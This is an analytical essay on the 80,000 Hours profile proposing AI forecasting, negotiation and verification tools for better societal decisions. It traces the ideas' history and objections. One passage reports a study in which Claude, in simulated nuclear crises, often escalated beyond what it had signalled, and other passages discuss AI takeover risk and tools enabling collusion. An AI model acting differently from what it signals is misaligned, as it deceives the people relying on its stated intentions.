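# The 80,000 Hours profile on using AI to improve societal decision-making

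## From reforming institutions to building AI tools, 2017 to mid-2025

Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote "Using AI to enhance societal decision making" for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in September 2025. The article is one of the charity's problem profiles, which assess how valuable it is for more people to work on a world problem and how they can do so. Qureshi proposes that a few hundred well-suited people speed up the development of AI tools that help society find out what is true and reach agreements, so that these tools come into use before more dangerous AI arrives.

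80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a career, aims to help people find careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems. It keeps a public list of these problems, which it last overhauled in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours started with global poverty in 2009, then turned to factory farming and future generations, and later to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from AI first.

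### How the charity compares problems

80,000 Hours asks how big a problem is (scale), how few resources it gets (neglectedness) and how much of it extra work would solve (tractability, which it also calls solvability). Its career guide chapter *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rough rule that these factors multiply. Other things equal, an extra person has ten times the impact on a problem that is ten times bigger or ten times more neglected.

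The exact version is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It starts from what someone choosing a career would like to know, the good that one extra person (or dollar) does, and splits this into a product of ratios:

good done ÷ extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

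The percentages cancel, so the two sides of the equation are equal by definition. Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources, though in practice 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling the effort. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra person, which is 1% if a hundred people already work on the problem and 0.0001% if a million do. Because problems differ by factors of thousands, it converts each ratio into points, two for every factor of ten, and adds them.

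Two quirks of the method matter for AI tools. Carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria ranks above "global health", so defining a cause more narrowly can raise its rank. The neglectedness score usually counts only people who are trying to solve the problem. When most progress comes from others, such as companies seeking profit, their work lowers the tractability score instead, because extra deliberate effort solves less when others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

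### Better decisions before generative AI

The charity's interest in how societies make decisions goes back to 2017, when it published Jess Whittlestone's *Improving institutional decision-making* (2017). 80,000 Hours announced it in *New problem profile* (2017), which opened with the invasion of Iraq. American intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, but the phrase could just as easily have meant 80% or 70%, and the case for war looks different at those odds. *New problem profile* argued that if better methods could prevent such mistakes in powerful institutions, they would help with almost every other problem, including problems nobody had noticed yet.

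The remedies were techniques for people to use. In a conference talk that year, also titled *Improving institutional decision making*, Whittlestone singled out explicit forecasts and calibration training, which teaches people to be right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*, a Spanish translation of a version of the profile from about 2022, adds prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the Delphi method for pooling expert opinion. The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on forecasting included large randomised trials. There was less evidence for calibration training. Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy that offers it, had trained over 1,000 people and reported that 80% were perfectly calibrated after five exercises, but such training mostly uses trivia questions, which are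 very different from the questions a war cabinet faces.

Much of the recommended work was therefore testing. The translated profile illustrates the need for it with scenario analysis, a technique for curbing overconfidence by imagining a wider range of futures. Scholars had written thousands of papers on the technique, but nobody published an experiment on whether it made predictions more accurate until 2005, and that experiment found no improvement.

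Did the profile give numbers? 80,000 Hours did at one time publish a table of scores for its problems, and the writer of the blog post *Best problems to work on?* liked it enough to plot it in three dimensions. (The blogger's own first suggestion for the list was "fixing our collective epistemic systems".) The version behind the Spanish translation gives an estimate for each factor, and the charity's rubric turns these into points:

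| Factor | Estimate for institutional decision-making | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Near-optimal decisions would raise the expected value of the future by 0.1–1% | 12–14 |
| Neglectedness | 100–1,000 people work full-time on the most promising interventions | 6–8 |
| Tractability | Doubling the effort would go about 1% of the way | 4 |
| Sum | | 22–26 |

At 24 points, the middle of that range, one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.00001%, or one part in ten million. The charity advises against relying heavily on such absolute figures, and the four-point range means the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, keeps the headcount but replaces the other two estimates with words: the work "could have a large positive impact" and seems "moderately tractable".

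One reason for the retreat may be that people disagreed about what the problem was. Moss, Clayton and Green, who set out to organise the field in 2021, pointed out that Whittlestone had never defined the "key institutions" whose decisions needed improving. They also reported that some people in effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours comes from, found the cause fuzzy or too broad. 80,000 Hours now concedes that the people it consults "disagree a lot" about what to focus on.

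It also raises two other doubts. The first is that institutions rarely adopt methods that require effort now and promise abstract benefits later, so overcoming that resistance may matter more than inventing better methods. The second is that if good forecasts are worth money, businesses should already be paying for them. Prediction markets had not caught on, which could be evidence that they do not work very well, or a result of American gambling law. Both doubts come up again when the focus turns to AI.

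### Todd's proposal

On 19 May 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, proposed founding organisations that use AI to improve "epistemics" (our ability to know what is true) and to make better decisions on that basis. He credited the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Todd's post appeared on his own website as *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024) and a day later on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Project idea* (2024). The organisations might use language models to forecast, fine-tune models for accuracy in high-stakes fields, or build AI "decision coaches" that support a person's own thinking.

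Besides the new software, an argument about timing set this apart from the 2017 agenda. Somebody who worries that AI will advance very fast has reason to build something that improves as AI does, because then, as Todd put it, "if AI accelerates, your ability to help accelerates too". Calibration training doesn't improve in this way. Todd also had in mind a more specific class of decisions than those made by "key institutions". Deploying advanced AI will require very hard judgement calls, such as how likely it is that a given system is not aligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals its developers intended.

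### What would last

An obvious objection to a startup idea of this kind is that AI companies will make their models more accurate anyway, so it is unclear what is left for an altruist to do. Lukas Finnveden gave the most careful answer in August 2024 in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought. He credits Shulman with many of its ideas.

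Finnveden separates two kinds of work. The first is measuring AIs' epistemic capabilities and raising them, particularly relative to their other capabilities. The second is spreading what AIs find out and helping people trust it to the right degree, for example by founding an independent body to evaluate the truthfulness of popular AI systems or by promoting good laws on AI communication. If ministers ignore an excellent forecasting system or obey a mediocre one, the failure is one of trust, not capability. Adoption was already a problem in 2017, but there was little reason then to fear that governments would trust forecasters too much. Finnveden writes mostly about capabilities, but attributes this to how the essay came about, not to their being more important.

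In the essay, Finnveden says capabilities projects should be "durable", meaning that they meet two conditions. First, they should address problems that more computing power will not solve by default. This condition draws on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods running on more computation tend to overtake hand-built ones. Second, they should address problems on which industry has no strong incentive to spend heavily, which rules out making AIs better general-purpose agents. Two of Finnveden's examples meet both conditions. Researchers could run experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, or they could have AI write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk to produce training data.

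The second part of the test has become harder to pass in forecasting. The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch, a company on Finnveden's 2024 list of earlier work, now claims to be beating the stock market. A forecaster that profitable can be built without charitable help, though help may still be needed to get it to the people who decide whether to deploy an AI system.

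Finnveden thinks it is possible to advance "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy) separately from "building" (coding, AI research, biology), because different things hold them back. Building usually offers quick feedback and precise models, whereas understanding draws on messy evidence from many disciplines and has to contend with political bias. Methods for supervising AI where good feedback is scarce should therefore help understanding more than building. Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to each of these contrasts.

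Finnveden holds that most of the danger of AI taking over comes from "unforced errors", since hardly anyone powerful wants it to happen. Finnveden's probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about that danger. This is only one person's estimate, but it explains the enthusiasm for such tools. The case for acting early is weaker, as Finnveden acknowledges. It rests on the ideas that bad epistemics perpetuate themselves, because people who reason poorly cannot tell which methods are better, and that people will more readily back a truth-finding method before they learn that it contradicts them. Without some such effect, good tools would be developed eventually anyway, and little would be lost by waiting.

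### Forethought's three clusters and four levers

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt widened the idea beyond epistemics in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They sort the most promising applications of AI into three clusters, following the order in which people deal with a threat. Qureshi says the 80,000 Hours profile draws extensively on this paper.

Epistemic applications help people see challenges coming and work out what to do about them. They include forecasting, fact-checking and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions. Coordination-enabling applications help groups agree on a plan when each has its own incentives. An automated negotiator could process every party's confidential information and search for a deal that all of them prefer. AI arms inspectors could check compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets. This cluster also includes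 structured transparency, which means sharing only the information needed to detect a specific threat. Risk-targeted applications carry out such plans, for instance by automating AI safety research or screening for pandemic pathogens. The "AI decision-making tools" in the later profile are the epistemic and coordination clusters.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools can do harm. A small group could use them to take and keep power. Technology that makes commitments unbreakable could set off a race to make credible threats. It could also lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them.

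They mostly accept the worry about the market. Nobody is going to bring a key application forward by decades, and for the most obviously lucrative ones the gain may be only weeks or months. For applications that pay badly or are hard to envision, they think many months or even years are possible. These estimates are judgements, not measurements. But Forethought argues that small gains can matter a great deal when AI is moving quickly, because a few months may determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it protects against. Influencing the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technology development. Speeding up a useful tool also has a practical advantage, because one team can do it alone, whereas delaying a harmful tool often takes a consensus.

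The paper describes four ways of speeding an application up:

- **Data and evaluation.** Models learn from examples and from scores. Someone who wants AI that catches serious mistakes in decisions could collect a dataset of known mistakes, and someone who wants better negotiation tools could build a benchmark that grades them.
- **Scaffolding and post-training.** A scaffold is a program that leads a finished model through a task with prompts, tools and advice. Post-training adjusts the model itself after its main training. Both can greatly improve performance on a particular job.
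- **Compute allocation.** As AI takes over research and development, progress will depend increasingly on where the computing power goes. Persuading AI companies and governments to reserve some for the important applications could then count for a lot.
- **Non-technical barriers.** Sometimes the AI is good enough and people still do not use it. The remedy may be a better interface, a trusted brand, privacy protections, or an institution that has prepared to adopt the tool.

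Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt depart from Finnveden's test on scaffolding. The next generation of models may well make a scaffold redundant, and the word "durable" in Finnveden's test was meant to exclude such work. They argue that the work can still be worth doing if the boost falls in a critical period, or if it yields data that speeds up later work. Much then depends on knowing when the critical period is, because a scaffold built a year too early will be obsolete by the time it is needed.

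### The turn to AGI and the June 2025 list

While this literature was growing, 80,000 Hours was reorganising itself around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people can do. Niel Bowerman and the charity announced the change on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), though the charity's current problem list dates the decision to April. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: AGI by 2030 looked plausible, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to have an influence before laws and norms settled. The charity would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. It would judge new articles by how much the work they described helps AI go better, and a new article on training officials to forecast would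 have been hard to justify by that standard.

80,000 Hours announced a revised problem list on 26 June 2025, according to a bibliographic record. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and removed institutional decision-making, global priorities research and building effective altruism. It called the three it removed "meta" problems, meaning approaches to solving other problems, and said it had always found them difficult to rank against the problems they were supposed to help with. It still considered them very important and left the articles online.

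The same could largely be said of AI decision-making tools, which are also valuable mostly because they help people deal with other problems. Three months later, 80,000 Hours published a separate problem profile on these tools.

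## The case the profile made in September 2025

The argument in 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* comes down to five premises:

1. People and institutions often make terrible decisions because they get the facts wrong, fail to predict what will happen, or fail to coordinate on a response.
2. AGI could compress a century of progress into a decade, which would raise the stakes of decisions and leave less time to make them.
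3. AI tools could correct these failures.
4. Extra people could make the tools arrive sooner.
5. Even a small speed-up could matter a great deal.

The article opens with three examples of bad decisions. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19, and countries rushed into wars that every side later regretted. In the first two cases, somebody already had the facts and a decent forecast, but the people in power did not act on them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people sometimes see a problem and do too little about it. Still, better information may not help a government that ignores the information it has.

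### Less time to decide

In the audio version of the article, Qureshi (2025) credits the "century in a decade" claim to Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) bases the claim on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more hardware. If AI effort equalled human effort one year and these trends continued, total effort would be about thirteen times larger the next year. Technology would not advance thirteen times as fast, because many fields depend on slow or expensive experiments, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a hundred years of progress in less than ten.

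To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same. The danger is that technology speeds up while people and institutions stay slow, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

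This reasoning also implies a limit to how much advice can help. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions down. Even if a tool produces an excellent briefing in seconds, the minister still has to read it and the parliament still has to vote.

### What each tool would do

Qureshi argues that AI tools could help because AI takes in more information than people do, works faster and can practise one task millions of times. How much practice helps depends on the task. A Go program can be scored as soon as each game ends, but nobody can score a treaty proposal or a moral argument that quickly.

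Many political disagreements stem from factual mistakes. An AI fact-checker more reliable and impartial than any human could settle some of them, if both sides accept its verdicts. Forethought suggests that AI could also grade other AI systems for truthfulness, so that people know which ones to trust.

Forecasting systems address failures of prediction. An institution could use them to estimate how likely an event is, or to model the effects of each of several policies before choosing one.

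Tools for moral reasoning, which Qureshi calls more speculative, would help people think through hard ethical questions and perhaps agree more often. They fit the article's diagnosis only loosely, because it doesn't list moral error among the causes of bad decisions. A government could have all its facts and forecasts right and still do something monstrous. Forethought does make this point, and worries about moral errors that are subtle but catastrophic.

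Negotiation tools are meant to find deals that the parties would otherwise miss. A tool might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. This should help most when there are many parties and little time. Forethought suggests examining what each possible coalition would think of a deal, which is far too much work for human diplomats.

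Verification systems help when parties want a deal but don't trust each other to keep it. If an impartial system monitors for violations, each party can sign without relying on the other's good faith. Forethought thinks sufficiently robust systems might even enforce some treaty provisions, though that would go beyond advising people.

A common reason for refusing inspections is that an inspector looking for weapons also sees everything else. With structured transparency, an AI system could carry out the inspection and report only the answer to one question, such as whether a laboratory is building something dangerous.

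### Would the tools prevent a war?

In a footnote, 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon to support its diagnosis. It reports that leaders often choose war because they have difficulty sharing information or making reliable commitments. This is accurate but leaves out the incentives that make sharing information difficult, and those incentives determine which tools would help.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) tries to explain why rational states sometimes fight, even though war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability p, and war costs A and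 B the fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b.

One reason is that leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both sides are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. Sharing their information would expose the mistake. But a state that claims to be strong gets a better deal whether or not it is strong, so its rival has no reason to believe the claim. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

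The other reason is that states cannot make their promises binding. Suppose a rising power's chance of winning a war is about to go up from p₁ to p₂. It would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could hold it to that. Fearon shows that the declining state does better to attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that states give to the next period relative to this one, and c is the cost of war to the declining state. Roughly, attacking is rational for that state if its expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. Neither side in this model has secrets or misjudges anything, so there are no mistakes for a better analyst to correct.

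*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to AI and treats commitment as the harder problem. Satellites can spot a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, so countries hold plenty of private information. But the first country to build superintelligence may gain so large a lead that no other country can punish it for breaking a promise. The post considers such a lead more likely than not if only one country builds it.

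Verification can change incentives, because it gives each side a reason not to cheat as long as others can still punish cheating. In the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates promised to use spy satellites to monitor both sides' compliance and to share the results. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites an account that attributes the mediation's success to this promise and to Gates's warning that war would hurt both countries.

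Fearon argues that even if monitoring had not been a problem in 1914, a stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans because Austria would have had to let it. For AI, this suggests verifying a limit on how much power a country gains, while its rivals can still react, rather than a promise about how it will use that power later. Fearon's model allows for such limits, since a rising state may want to restrain its own growth to avoid being attacked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts this type of model to a state that leads in AI and wants to show that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. It examines four kinds of costly signal, including tying one's own hands. An AI adviser's opinion that the leading state is trustworthy would not be a costly signal.

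Structured transparency addresses problems caused by private information. Before the war of 1904, Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain its strength without revealing how it planned to win, and Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims. A system that both sides trusted to confirm one fact while keeping the rest secret might have solved both problems. It could also backfire, because a country that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more frightened.

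Negotiation tools mostly add analysis. An AI mediator that simulates thousands of deals still needs to know what each side would accept, and each side has reason to exaggerate. Even if confidentiality keeps an opponent from exploiting honest answers, each side may still be tempted to lie. Fearon cites a 1983 paper by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the trade is worth to themselves, in general no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Their result applies to AI mediators too.

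Bluffing also persists when AI systems do the bargaining. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. At low levels of escalation, the actions of Anthropic's Claude matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of the time, it went further than it had signalled.

Fact-checkers and forecasting systems also add only analysis, but Fearon gives more reason to value analysis than the footnote suggests. He accepts that leaders with identical information may disagree about who would win because war is complicated, and he thinks this may matter more than military secrets. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took the other side's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. A forecaster that both sides trusted might therefore prevent some wars without changing anyone's incentives. Tools for moral reasoning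 might help too, since *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists different notions of fairness among the reasons intelligent agents fail to cooperate.

### The vaccine analogy

Qureshi argues that extra effort could make the tools available sooner, because there can be a lag between being able to build a product and getting it into use. For example, the mRNA technology behind COVID-19 vaccines was "proven in the mid 2000s", but the vaccines arrived in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

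"Proven" is too strong. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing a building block of mRNA reduced the immune reaction to it and helped cells make more protein. Researchers still had to engineer lipid nanoparticles, the fatty capsules that carry mRNA into cells, and *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines* dates the first clinical successes to the late 2010s. According to *Vaccines' New Era-RNA Vaccine*, clinical trials for rabies and influenza took place in 2013 and 2015. Research, rather than slow rollout, therefore accounts for much of the fifteen-year wait. But funding was also short, which supports the analogy. In Scientific American's *Scientists behind mRNA COVID Vaccines Win 2023 Nobel Prize*, Weissman recalls 25 years of "nonstop technical hurdles" and says, "We couldn't get funding".

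The development of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 is a better example. *An Overview of the Use of Nanoparticles in Vaccine Development* says that Moderna's vaccine took only a couple of days to design after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January, and that the first volunteer received it on 16 March. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial to 8 December. Most of the time in between went on trials, which were needed to show that the vaccines worked. AI tools may need a similar period of testing, for instance before two rival governments trust that a verification system can't be fooled. Starting those tests early may save more time than building the system faster.

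The analogy is weaker on how much a month gained matters. Vaccines within 100 days of the genome's release could have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, according to modelling that the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI commissioned and reports in *The 100 Days Mission*. For Rio de Janeiro alone, *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could together have prevented about 31,700 deaths. In a pandemic, every day gained saves lives. Qureshi's example for AI involves a deadline, and missing it by two months could be as bad as missing it by two years. In that example, verification tools that come a few months sooner might let people settle critical safety commitments before anyone develops dangerous systems.

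### When three months matter

Qureshi presents the strategy as a form of differential technology development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) model the approach on the advance of low-emission technologies to curb climate change. They write that it requires people to be able to anticipate what technologies will do and to change their relative timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

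To illustrate when speeding up a protective tool helps, suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in month 24, and a few people can bring the tool forward by three months.

| Tool due without their work | Tool arrives with their work | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Month 20 | Month 17 | None: the tool was coming first anyway |
| Month 26 | Month 23 | Reversed: the tool now comes first |
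| Month 36 | Month 33 | None: the tool is still nine months late |

The order changes only when the tool would have been late by less than the speed-up. If G is how many months late the tool would have been, and s is the speed-up in months, the expected benefit is

P(0 < G < s) × (benefit of having the tool first)

Nobody knows G. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months early to 24 months late, a three-month speed-up has a 3/48, or about 6%, chance of reversing the order. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time from zero to six months late, the chance is 50%. If it will be at least a year late, the chance is zero.

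Even 6% would be very valuable if having the tool first prevented a catastrophe. But Qureshi doesn't estimate the gap, and the case depends on it as much as on the stakes. There is some reason to expect a short gap, because the same generation of models may make both the danger and the tool possible. Faster AI progress would then bring both dates forward together. Adoption might not keep up, however. If a verification system works in month 23 but governments don't accept it until month 30, it is six months late.

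The example is too strict in one respect, because a late tool may still limit the damage and an early one gives people time to learn to use it. The speed-up also only has to last through the critical period. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept that market forces may wipe out a head start, but suggest this could take a year or two.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability in words

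The profile judges scale, neglectedness and tractability qualitatively, but gives no numerical estimates for them. The lack of numbers may be partly due to the format, since Zershaaneh Qureshi introduced the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum as a "medium-depth, introductory resource".

On scale, 80,000 Hours says the stakes "could be existential", which describes how badly the arrival of advanced AI could go. The scale of this particular problem is smaller, because it includes only the danger from decisions the tools could improve. For example, if the main danger is that no state can make a binding promise, the problem's scale excludes any part of that danger that verification cannot fix.

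On neglectedness, the profile reports that there are "only a handful of projects" in this area, while billions of dollars go to more general AI agents. This is the easiest of the three judgements to check and the quickest to go out of date. The profile gives no headcount, so neglectedness can't be scored using the charity's own method.

As evidence of tractability, 80,000 Hours says that some of the tools may be "buildable with today's technology" and that there is "lots of low-hanging fruit". But extra effort to build tools solves little of the problem if officials do not use them. 80,000 Hours also says the low-hanging fruit exists because so few projects have pursued it. That advantage already belongs under neglectedness, so a numerical score that also included it under tractability would count it twice.

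## The objections it answers and how strongly it recommends the work

80,000 Hours discusses three objections to its proposal: that the work would bring dangerous AI closer, that people would misuse the decision-making tools, and that the tools may be less neglected than they look. They look neglected compared with general AI agents, which attract billions of dollars, but some of that money may end up paying for the tools.

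### Would companies build the tools anyway?

80,000 Hours agrees with this objection "to some extent". Working on something usually makes less difference if companies already have a reason to build it. But the charity thinks extra people could still bring the tools forward, either by finishing first or by attracting money and knowledge that speed up later projects. Waiting for the market might mean getting good tools only after AGI has arrived. Some tools also have little commercial appeal. For example, there is less money in helping people reason about ethics than in selling financial forecasts to traders.

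In a footnote, the charity suggests that only someone with an extreme belief in the efficiency of markets would disagree. But a sceptic need only think that markets, even if slow and wasteful, could still outpace a small team funded by donations.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways such a team's work could fail to make a difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Automation may soon make the work trivially easy to repeat, or a new approach may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Investors may also respond to a charitable project by moving their own money elsewhere. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a forecasting tool, and companies that had planned to build one spend $8 million less as a result. Total spending on forecasting rises by only $2 million, and the companies' $8 million may go into something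 less useful or more dangerous.

80,000 Hours doesn't think these problems are fatal. Builders can choose work that is slow to automate, such as work that depends on human input, and can favour good datasets over software tailored to one model. They can also show that a product is valuable so that others invest in it.

A successful prototype attracts investors who had overlooked the product, but it replaces the work of those who were about to build it. This makes it hard to get both of the benefits that 80,000 Hours hopes for. A tool for ethical reasoning, for example, has few commercial rivals, but for the same reason a good prototype will not attract many investors, so its makers would have to seek further money from charities and governments.

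On a 2025 podcast with Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob argued that there is plenty of room to speed things up. AI models often have an ability months before anyone turns it into a usable product, and AI startups were growing much faster than other startups used to, suggesting more opportunities than people pursuing them. Vaintrob also recalled Epoch AI research finding that improvements made after a model's main training could help as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Even a temporary boost of that size could help at a critical moment. The startup figures are weaker evidence because they mostly describe products that investors already like.

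80,000 Hours says there is much less commercial pressure to predict things other than markets. But trading firms have reason to predict wars, elections and new regulations, because these all move prices. They have little reason to share their forecasts with a foreign ministry, so the lasting gap might be in governments' access to forecasts. Vaintrob says the market may serve officials and policymakers badly because they don't spend much on technology.

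### Would the work speed up dangerous AI?

Work on the tools could increase knowledge, hype and investment in AI generally, and so bring AGI forward. 80,000 Hours also worries that better forecasting might make AI systems better planners, and it thinks excellent planners could disempower humans. It replies that any effect on hype would be tiny compared with existing investment, and that people can choose safer projects, such as fact-checkers rather than tools that plan or persuade. Some speed-up could also be worth accepting if the tools help enough.

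A project could be too small to affect AI progress and still have an outsized effect on decisions, because the same budget can be a tiny share of one field and a large share of another. For example, $10 million adds 0.01% to a field that spends $100 billion, but 50% to a field that spends $20 million. This is a good argument that a small project can speed up the building of tools, but a weaker argument that it can change decisions, because ministers who are offered a tool also have civil servants, lobbyists and newspapers competing for their attention.

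The argument also assumes that a project's effect on AI progress is proportional to its budget. But if a small team discovers how to train models to reason well about questions without clear answers, AI companies can copy the method for free. 80,000 Hours also answered the previous objection partly by saying that a project could attract investment and spread knowledge. Both answers hold only if that money and knowledge improve decision-making tools without advancing AI in general very much.

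Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this is likely for some applications, such as automated negotiation. Work on negotiation could bring advanced AI forward by adding to the hype, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI research, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automating research is different, because progress in one area can spill over into others. In such cases they would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the benefit of having more time to prepare. If a project brings a tool forward by s months and advanced AI forward by t months, it is worth doing when

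s × (value of having the tool a month earlier) > t × (value of an extra month to prepare)

Suppose a project makes a decision-making tool available three months earlier but also speeds up advanced AI. If advanced AI arrives one day earlier, the project does net harm only if a month of preparation is worth more than about 90 times as much as having the tool a month earlier. If advanced AI arrives a month earlier, that threshold falls to three times. Nobody has measured how much any of these tools would speed up advanced AI, and people who worry about AI disagree about how much an extra month of preparation is worth.

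A tool can pass this test and still be dangerous. A good negotiator has to plan strategically and persuade, and 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding those abilities. A negotiation tool might therefore teach AI systems to out-bargain people, even if it has no effect on when AGI arrives. A fact-checker seems safer, but it doesn't help rivals who can't trust each other's promises.

### The case for slowing down

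Someone who fears the pace of AI might prefer to slow it down directly. 80,000 Hours sees a role for regulation, and perhaps for campaigns to pause frontier AI development. It argues that people can build decision-making tools at the same time, and that this will probably meet less resistance because it doesn't threaten powerful companies' profits. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that slowing technology down is inherently somewhat adversarial, and that if one investor or developer holds back, others may fill the gap. They would include slowing down in a portfolio of strategies but think it less promising and less neglected than building tools.

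These are mostly arguments about what is easier. A slowdown would achieve more if it worked, because delaying a dangerous capability by three months gives every protective tool, law and safety project three more months, while speeding up one tool helps only that tool. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As 80,000 Hours describes their position, generally capable AI is basically impossible to control with current methods, and the only answer is to stop building it. If they are right, better advice helps only if it leads governments to stop its development. Forethought is enthusiastic about the tools, but its *Better Futures* also lists slowing the intelligence explosion (the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research) as a way to keep humanity's options open.

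A slowdown may depend on some of the tools. Countries will be reluctant to stop unless they can check that others have stopped too, so people who favour a pause have a reason to work on verification in particular. Forethought also suggests that coordination tools could help people agree to go slowly enough with AI. Both strategies can happen at once, but someone choosing a career still faces a trade-off, because years spent building a forecaster can't also be spent campaigning.

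### When cooperation is collusion

80,000 Hours accepts that a group with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain an illegitimate advantage and, in an extreme case, seize power. It still expects the tools to prevent more harm than they cause, because it thinks malicious people are uncommon. It says that when companies pollute rivers or governments start unnecessary wars, the usual cause is a failure of fact-checking, prediction, negotiation or something similar.

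The river is a poor example. A company may know exactly what it is dumping and who lives downstream, and do it anyway because the harm falls on other people. It needn't be malicious or mistaken. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discusses this kind of harm in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay that 80,000 Hours cites in a footnote. He argues that the world is much better off if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, but that partial cooperation can be worse than none when a group gains at the expense of outsiders. His examples include sellers who fix prices, a lobbyist who bribes a politician, and citizens who sacrificed themselves for Germany or Japan in the Second World War.

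He illustrates the problem with a game. Three people, A, B and C, share a prize, and any two of them can seize all of it. They start with a third each. A and B then take half each and leave C with nothing, so C offers A two thirds to switch sides. B then offers C two thirds. The bargaining never ends because, however they divide the prize, some pair has at most two thirds of it between them and can do better by taking the whole.

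According to Buterin, obstacles keep real groups from plundering each other all the time. Would-be colluders hold out for a bigger share, fear that a partner will back out or report them, or know that what they are planning is wrong. AI could weaken the first two obstacles. A negotiation tool could find a split that every conspirator accepts, and a verification tool could reassure each of them that the others are sticking to the plan. Structured transparency could also do damage. The secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because voters can't prove how they voted. A system that confirmed how someone voted while keeping everything else private would be very useful to a vote-buyer.

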